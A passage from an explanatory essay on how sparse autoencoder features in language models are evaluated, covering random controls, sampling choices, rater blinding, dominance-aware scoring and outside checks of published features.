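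They took an activation vector $x_s$ from one sentence and another, $x_t$, from a sentence that differed only in, say, the order of the names. They then looked for a small set $R$ of features to remove and a small set $A$ to add that would turn one vector into the other as nearly as possible, by minimizing

$$\Big\| x_s - \sum_{i\in R} f_i(x_s)\,d_i + \sum_{i\in A} f_i(x_t)\,d_i - x_t \Big\|.$$

The edit could involve at most two, four or six features. It succeeded if the model then made the same prediction as it would have with the whole vector replaced. Nobody had to interpret the features, so attractive descriptions couldn't influence the result.

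SAEs trained on sentences of this type could change the order of the names and, to a small extent, the name the model should answer with. SAEs trained on the same sentences with a frozen random decoder did "much worse", which is good evidence that learned directions can matter. The limit on the number of features probably helps explain why this test is more sensitive than the others. Enough random directions can approximate almost any change, but two or four are unlikely to add up to the right one.

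In the same experiment, SAEs trained on general web text, as SAEs usually are, did only about as well as the frozen-decoder SAEs. The web-text SAEs often needed 32 or more features for a noticeable effect. The comparison favored the frozen-decoder SAEs, because only they had trained on the sentences used in the test. Makelov and colleagues also say they didn't tune their SAEs exhaustively. Still, learned directions showed an advantage only in SAEs specialized to one task, and that advantage may not extend to the general-purpose SAEs shown on most feature pages.

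Both kinds of SAE also did worse than directions the researchers computed by averaging activations for each name and each order. When they used these directions, replacing a single feature gave the intended prediction more than 80% of the time.

### How much the scores vary by chance

A difference between 0.87 and 0.90 means little until we know how much the score varies from one run to the next. Chanin scored a single SAE five times with different random seeds. Automated interpretability averaged 0.839, with a standard deviation $s$ of 0.004. For a difference between two single runs to be reliable at the 95% level, it has to exceed

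$$t_{0.025,\,4}\; s\sqrt{2} \approx 3.93\,s,$$

where $t_{0.025,4}$ allows for having estimated $s$ from only five runs. The threshold comes to about 0.016, which is reassuringly small.

But each of these runs used 1,000 features, while Korznikov and colleagues scored 200 features per SAE in a single run. Most of the noise comes from which features happen to be drawn, so with 200 features the threshold would be roughly 0.035, and a gap of 0.03 is slightly below it. The two teams' procedures aren't identical, so this is only a rough guide, but it suggests that we can't tell from the interpretability scores whether the trained SAE was better.

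A score can be highly repeatable on one SAE and still be poor at comparing SAEs. Chanin trained four variants of one design with three random seeds each and scored them at ten stages of training. Only seven of 34 measures showed a difference between the variants that stood out from the variation between seeds and stages, and automated interpretability wasn't one of them. Shi and colleagues report that in a comparison of SAEs that differed much more, its signal-to-noise ratio was 1.8, while the best probing benchmark's was between 5.4 and 6.6. A small gain in interpretability reported for a new SAE design from one training run may therefore be due to chance.

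The audit also found a problem besides noise. For artificial data, Chanin built an SAE that perfectly reproduced its share of the true features, yet it scored below 11 of 35 trained SAEs on a benchmark for removing spurious correlations. Nobody can run this check on automated interpretability, because artificial activations have no text for a language model to describe.

### Evidence that random controls don't match

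How much a clear feature proves depends on how often a random control would produce one. As a made-up example, suppose that 80% of the features from a trained network look clear, and 70% of those from a random network do. If a feature is equally likely to come from either network before we look at it, a clear one has only a 53% chance of coming from the trained network. Now suppose we also require the feature to fire on many different tokens. If 10% of the trained network's features pass but only 0.5% of the random network's do, a feature that passes is 95% likely to come from the trained network. A stricter test can therefore be more informative, even if most features fail it.

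The near-equal scores of random controls don't show that SAEs learn nothing, because two models can get the same score on an easy test without having learned the same things. Heap and colleagues explicitly don't claim that SAEs capture nothing beyond what random networks contain, and their entropy measurements suggest that SAEs do capture more. Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a critique of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not a verdict against SAEs. They recommend that anyone proposing a new design train all three controls alongside it and report the gap on each measure.

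This argument weakens some of the evidence for Anthropic's showcase features more than the rest. The Arabic-script feature responds to something visible in the tokens themselves, so an SAE for a random network might well find a similar feature, and the top examples for the two could look the same. The experiment that removed the feature provides stronger evidence, because a random network makes no useful predictions of Arabic text that the removal could worsen. The Golden Gate Bridge feature's response to several languages is also stronger evidence. Random weights might preserve the differences between the bridge's names in those languages, but nothing about random weights would link those names to the same bridge.

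## How to draw and read a random sample of features

Heap and colleagues judged each SAE by 100 of its features, and Korznikov and colleagues used 200. Researchers usually draw features at random to avoid hand-picking examples, and this works well for that purpose. But they still have to decide which features are eligible, how many to draw and what the raters see. These choices can easily change the result by ten points or more.

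### Which features are eligible

Most SAEs have some dead features, which never or hardly ever fire. Researchers usually leave them out of the sample, because a feature that never fires gives a rater nothing to interpret. But if 40% of an SAE's features are dead and 70% of the live ones are clear, only 42% of all its features are clear.

Definitions of a dead feature also vary. Templeton and colleagues counted a feature as dead if it never fired over 10 million tokens, while Korznikov and colleagues excluded any feature that fired on fewer than one in a million tokens. A feature that fires once in 2 million tokens would almost certainly be alive under the first rule and dead under the second.

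Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, ran about 122,000 tokens through 610 SAEs and found that almost every feature fired at least once. When they counted features that fired less than once in a thousand tokens as dead, the typical share of dead features rose to roughly 80% in some SAE designs.

*ScopeSAE* (2026) gives each method an interpretability score averaged over 100 features drawn at random from a pool of "interpretable features", which have already passed filters for activation and number of contexts. The score describes only the features in that pool, so a method with 1,000 features in its pool could get the same score as one with 10,000.

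### How many features to draw

Suppose raters find 70 clear features in a random sample of 100. If $\hat p$ is the share in the sample, $n$ is the sample size and $z = 1.96$, a standard 95% interval for the share in the whole SAE (the Wilson interval) is

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}.$$

This gives an interval of about 60% to 78%. The table shows the interval for other sample sizes when 70% of the sampled features are clear, and the chance that the sample includes at least one feature of a kind that makes up one in 1,000.

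| Features drawn | 95% interval for the clear share | Chance of including the rare kind |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 52% to 83% | 3% |
| 100 | 60% to 78% | 10% |
| 400 | 65% to 74% | 33% |
| 1,000 | 67% to 73% | 63% |

A sample of 100 is therefore good enough to show that most features are clear, but it is nearly useless for finding rare ones. In an SAE with 12 million live features, a kind that makes up one in 1,000 has 12,000 members, yet a sample of 100 has only a 9.5% chance of including one (rounded to 10% in the table). A 95% chance requires a sample of about 3,000. Finding 100 harmless features is thus weak evidence that an SAE has no features for deception. A targeted search is better for finding those, although it brings back the problem of selection.

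Comparing two SAEs takes larger samples than describing one, because the share of clear features is uncertain for both. *C$^{2}$R* (2026) proposes a training method to reduce absorption and reports, based on 128 features per SAE, that it doesn't significantly affect interpretability. If raters called each feature clear or unclear, and about 70% were clear, the difference between two such samples would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. The paper's test instead has a language model make predictions about 15 unseen texts per feature, so its margin may well be smaller, but samples of this size could still miss a moderate effect.

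SAEBench draws 1,000 features by default. Chanin suggests replacing fresh random draws with reproducible selections that carry over from one SAE to another. That would remove some noise, but it isn't easy. Feature 500 in one SAE has no particular relation to feature 500 in another, so researchers would need another way to match them. An unrepresentative selection would also skew the results every time somebody reused it.

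### What the raters see

A randomly drawn feature can still look clearer than it is if raters see only its strongest activations. *ScopeSAE* has this weakness because its judge, GPT-4o, is given only the top-activating contexts.

Zhou and colleagues used artificial data to test how much the examples on a page depend on the cutoff when the page shows every example above it. Raising the average activation from 6 to 6.08 shifted 3.2% of the probability with a hard cutoff and 1.5% with their smoother weighting. The hard cutoff was about twice as sensitive, but a 3.2% shift would replace only about three examples in a hundred, which is much less instability than they warned about.

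I would show raters random examples from the feature's whole range of activation strengths, along with texts on the same subject that don't activate it, so they can notice when an interpretation is too broad.

Blinding and controls matter because people find patterns even in random text, as the BERT annotators did. Suppose raters call 70% of features clear but also call 30% of pages of random text clear, without knowing which pages are which. If they recognize every truly clear feature, the true share $x$ satisfies

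$$x + 0.3(1-x) = 0.7,$$

so $x$ is about 57%. Nobody could make this correction without the random pages. If the raters knew which pages were random, they would probably judge those more harshly, and the correction would be too small. (Features from a network with random weights are a more demanding control, because they can be perfectly coherent.)

Another option is to give raters a task with a right answer. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) describes the word intrusion task, in which people see a set of words associated with one topic and pick out the one that doesn't belong. Raters can do the same with texts that activate a feature. This measures whether they can find the common element, not whether they feel confident about it. The choice of intruder matters, because a recipe will stand out among five legal texts even to someone who doesn't know which legal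 phrase activates the feature.

*SAEExplainer* used harder alternatives, which were similar in meaning to the activating text but didn't activate the feature. Three annotators each judged 50 features by reading a description and choosing which of two texts activated the feature. The researchers randomized the order of the features, questions and answers. Annotators averaged 31 correct answers out of 50 with descriptions from Neuronpedia and nearly 44 with the paper's own. Guessing would average 25, and one person who guessed throughout would score 31 or more about 6% of the time. The Neuronpedia descriptions were therefore not much help in telling texts that activate a feature from similar texts that don't, although the researchers who made the comparison have a competing method.

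Language models now judge most large samples. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* treats this as valid only to the extent that the model's judgments correlate strongly with people's. The measure of agreement matters. In *C$^{2}$R*, GPT-5-mini matched human answers 97.3% of the time, but the correlation was only 0.74. If both figures describe the same yes-or-no answers, one answer probably made up about 94% of the total, and a judge that always gave that answer would have matched people about 94% of the time.

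### Dominant features

A uniform random sample can be wrong for the question being studied because it counts every feature equally, while a few features carry much more of the activation than the rest. Zhang and Wang looked at the ten most frequently firing features in each of a set of SAEs that had between about 4,000 and 131,000 features. In the median SAE, these ten supplied 7.8% of the total activation on an input, and in some SAEs they supplied over 30%. A random sample of 100 features from an SAE with 65,536 has a 1.5% chance of including any of the ten.

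Zhang and Wang call a feature's share of the total activation its dominance. For feature $i$ on input $x$, it is

$$\rho_i(x) = \frac{|f_i(x)|}{\sum_j |f_j(x)|}.$$

If three features fire on a token, with activations of 6, 3 and 1, their dominance is 60%, 30% and 10%. A feature's mean dominance is the average over all inputs, including those on which it does not fire.

As an invented example, suppose an SAE has 10,000 features and 100 of them supply half of all the activation. If 40% of those 100 are clear and 80% of the others are, a uniform sample will find that about 80% of features are clear. But clear features supply only 60% of the activation. The 80% is the right figure for someone who opens a random feature page. The 60% is more relevant to someone who wants to explain what the model is doing on a particular input, because the dominant features will keep turning up. (Even then, a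 large share of the activation doesn't guarantee a large effect on the output.)

In their Dominance-Aware Monosemanticity Evaluation (DAME), Zhang and Wang rank the eligible features by mean dominance, divide them into four equal groups and draw 20 from each to make sure that the sample includes dominant features.

A feature is eligible only if it fires in at least 80 sequences, so that there are enough examples for every step. With the typical settings listed in the appendix (50 batches of 32 sequences, each 16 tokens long), this is 5% of sequences. In an SAE with 65,536 features, of which 40 fire on each token, the average feature fires in at most 1% of such sequences and would not qualify. So even the least dominant group consists of features that fire fairly often, and the results don't cover the rare features that make up most of a large SAE.

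### Ranking three examples

The small language model Mistral-7B then reads the 20 sequences that most strongly activate a feature, without seeing the activation values, and is instructed to describe the feature in at most 15 words. The same model answers 20 questions using the description. In each, it has to rank three other sequences by activation, one each from groups with high, medium and low activation. The low group can include sequences on which the feature doesn't fire. The feature's score is the share of questions in which all three sequences are in the right order.

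Guessing would succeed one time in six. A model that always recognized the low example but guessed between the other two would score 50%.

Zhang and Wang prefer ranking by activation strength to asking whether a feature fires, because a yes-or-no answer doesn't distinguish weak activations from strong ones. They invented 80 features and wrote two descriptions of each, one correct and one that swapped the situations with high and medium activation. Ranking gave the correct description a higher score for all 80 features, while the yes-or-no methods did so for at most 22. A yes-or-no test could hardly tell the two descriptions apart, because both give the same conditions for firing. The experiment shows that ranking detects mistakes about strength, but it doesn't show that such mistakes are common or important.

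The main study covers over 600 SAEs and more than 28,000 sampled features. At 80 features per SAE, 28,000 features would come from only about 350 SAEs, so the ranking results probably cover fewer than the full 600. Accuracy averaged 61.8% for the most dominant quarter of features and 64.1% for the rest. The dominant quarter had lower accuracy in 65.2% of the SAEs.

The table shows the results for seven SAE designs. The last column gives the median number of features active at once, as a share of the number of dimensions in the SAE's input activations.

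| SAE design | Accuracy, most dominant quarter | Difference from the rest, in points | Features active at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 61.5% | −5.9 | 5% |
| TopK | 59.2% | −5.1 | 7% |
| Matryoshka | 61.6% | −4.0 | 5% |
| PAnneal | 67.1% | −3.2 | 21% |
| Standard ReLU | 60.5% | −1.1 | 33% |
| JumpReLU | 58.7% | +1.1 | 53% |
| Gated | 60.8% | +1.7 | 127% |

The two designs without a deficit, JumpReLU and Gated, also have the most features active at once. Zhang and Wang suspect that the designs' default training settings explain the absence of a deficit, since no feature can be very dominant when hundreds of others are active. On artificial data, where they controlled sparsity directly, the deficit was significant in all 15 JumpReLU SAEs but in only 3 of the 15 Gated ones. This supports their explanation much more for JumpReLU than for Gated.

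### How much the deficit matters

On average, the dominant features score only about 5% worse than the others, measured from the one in six that guessing would achieve. The result is highly significant (p < 0.0000001) because there are so many SAEs, but it is weak evidence about any one of them. With 20 questions for each of 20 dominant and 60 other features, chance variation in the answers alone gives the difference a standard error of nearly 3 percentage points. Zhang and Wang recommend testing features at different levels of dominance before using them to explain a model, but a single run of their test would often miss a deficit of average size or find one that isn't there.

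Their robustness checks show that the deficit isn't simply a result of how often dominant features fire. When they matched each dominant feature with another of similar frequency, the dominant ones were still 2.1 points worse (95% interval 1.1 to 3.1). Allowing longer descriptions made little difference.

The size of the deficit depends heavily on which language models write and use the descriptions. Zhang and Wang tried Mistral-7B and the much stronger GPT-5.6 Sol in each role on six SAEs. The average deficit was 11 points when Mistral-7B did both, 19 when GPT-5.6 Sol did both, and only 3 or 4 when one model wrote the descriptions and the other used them. The consistent direction is reassuring, but it is hard to tell from these figures how large the deficit is.

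The gap between dominant features and the rest also varied with the model. In the GPT-2 Small SAEs that Zhang and Wang trained themselves, dominant features did 2.7 points better than the rest. They also tested public SAEs for larger models, and dominant features did worse in 75% of those for Gemma-2-9B, 42% for Qwen3-8B, 50% for Qwen3-14B and 42% for Qwen3-32B. We would expect about half if dominance made no difference, so the Qwen3 results are not evidence that the deficit is general.

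The most revealing check used a yes-or-no test on two SAEs where ranking had found deficits of 11.8 and 9.5 points. The deficits disappeared, with differences of +0.1 and +0.4 points. Zhang and Wang take this as a failure of the yes-or-no test. But the descriptions of dominant features may be just as good at predicting when the features fire, and worse only at predicting how strongly. A feature could respond to one concept throughout its range and still be hard to rank, particularly when the description comes from its top 20 examples. I therefore think Zhang and Wang go too far in calling such features "functionally polysemantic".

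The artificial data gives some support to the stronger claim without relying on a language model as judge. One test measured whether a single known concept was reliably present when a feature fired, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The average was 0.08 to 0.09 for dominant features, depending on the SAE's size, and 0.10 to 0.11 for the rest. The difference is again small and in the expected direction. Such low scores suggest that hardly any of these features reliably indicated a single known concept.

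The argument for sampling by dominance would hold even if dominant features turned out to be clearer than average, because a uniform sample would contain too few of them to show the difference.

Dominant features are also more likely to be near duplicates, which is a problem for any count of clear features. In the median SAE, the most dominant quarter of features had 1.64 times its proportional share of the links between features with very similar decoder directions. For example, in an SAE for the small model Pythia-160M, one feature fires on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". One fired 316 times and the other 57 times, but they fired together on only 7 tokens. Yet when Zhang and Wang added either feature's direction to the model's activations, the word "aim" usually became more likely. A rater would probably count these as two clear features with different meanings, although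 they had similar effects on the model in this test.

### Checks by outsiders

Readers don't have to trust a paper's sample if they can draw their own. Neuronpedia has a numbered page for each feature of many public SAEs, so anyone can choose a number at random and look at that page. GPT-4o-mini described feature 60570 of one SAE for Llama 3.1 8B, for example, as "words related to deception or inadequacy in performance". Searching for descriptions that mention deception doesn't give a random sample, because it selects features by what a language model wrote about them.

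Rare features are harder to check this way. The examples for this SAE come from 24,576 prompts of 128 tokens, or about 3.1 million tokens, so a feature that fires once in a million tokens would have only about three examples.

Some public collections are also incomplete. Goodfire, an interpretability company, removed about 30% of the features from its SAE for Llama 3.1 8B and 3.5% from the one for Llama 3.3 70B because it considered them harmful. If 70% of the remaining features in the 8B model's SAE were clear, the share for the whole SAE could be from 49% to 79%. The removed features are the ones that safety researchers would most want to examine. Public access can also end. According to a notice on *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*, Goodfire deprecated its public demonstration and programming interface in February 2026.

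Outside checks have sometimes changed what a published result seems to show. The clearest example is the test of OpenAI's best-scoring neuron descriptions by Huang, Geiger and colleagues, which was possible because OpenAI had published the descriptions.

*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* tested Anthropic's broader claims with public SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B. It reproduced the basic results, finding interpretable features and steering the model with them. But steering depended on the layer, the strength and the context, and features with similar themes were hard to tell apart. The researchers had no access to Claude, so they assumed that a different model would have broadly similar features. Their results are a reason not to generalize from the Golden Gate Bridge feature, but they don't show that Anthropic was wrong about that feature.

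Several groups had reported "reasoning features", which they found by comparing activations on step-by-step reasoning with activations on other text. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) used the same approach to select 100 candidates in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. They then took a few of the tokens that most strongly activated each candidate and inserted them into text that contained no reasoning. This activated between 45% and 90% of the candidates, depending on the combination. Many of the features evidently respond to words that are common in reasoning, such as "wait", even when the text contains no reasoning.

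They also explain why an SAE might prefer such words. Suppose reasoning adds a cue of strength 1 along one direction, and the rest of its effect is spread over 100 directions at strength 0.1 each. Both parts have the same total size, measured by the sum of squares. If the penalty on activations reduces each one by 0.15 and sets any activation below 0.15 to zero, the cue is reduced to 0.85 and the rest is removed entirely.

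For the candidates that passed the token test, a language model wrote text that contained no reasoning but still activated them, and paraphrased real reasoning so that it no longer did. No feature met all of the researchers' criteria. That standard is very strict, because a determined search will probably find exceptions for almost any feature, and a few exceptions don't show how often the feature is wrong on ordinary text. The token test is better evidence, because it used simple insertions and the researchers reported how many candidates failed. Ma and colleagues showed that the usual method of finding reasoning features mostly finds something else, which a random sample of an SAE's features would have been very unlikely to reveal. Because they selected their own candidates, they didn't show that any particular published feature was mislabeled.
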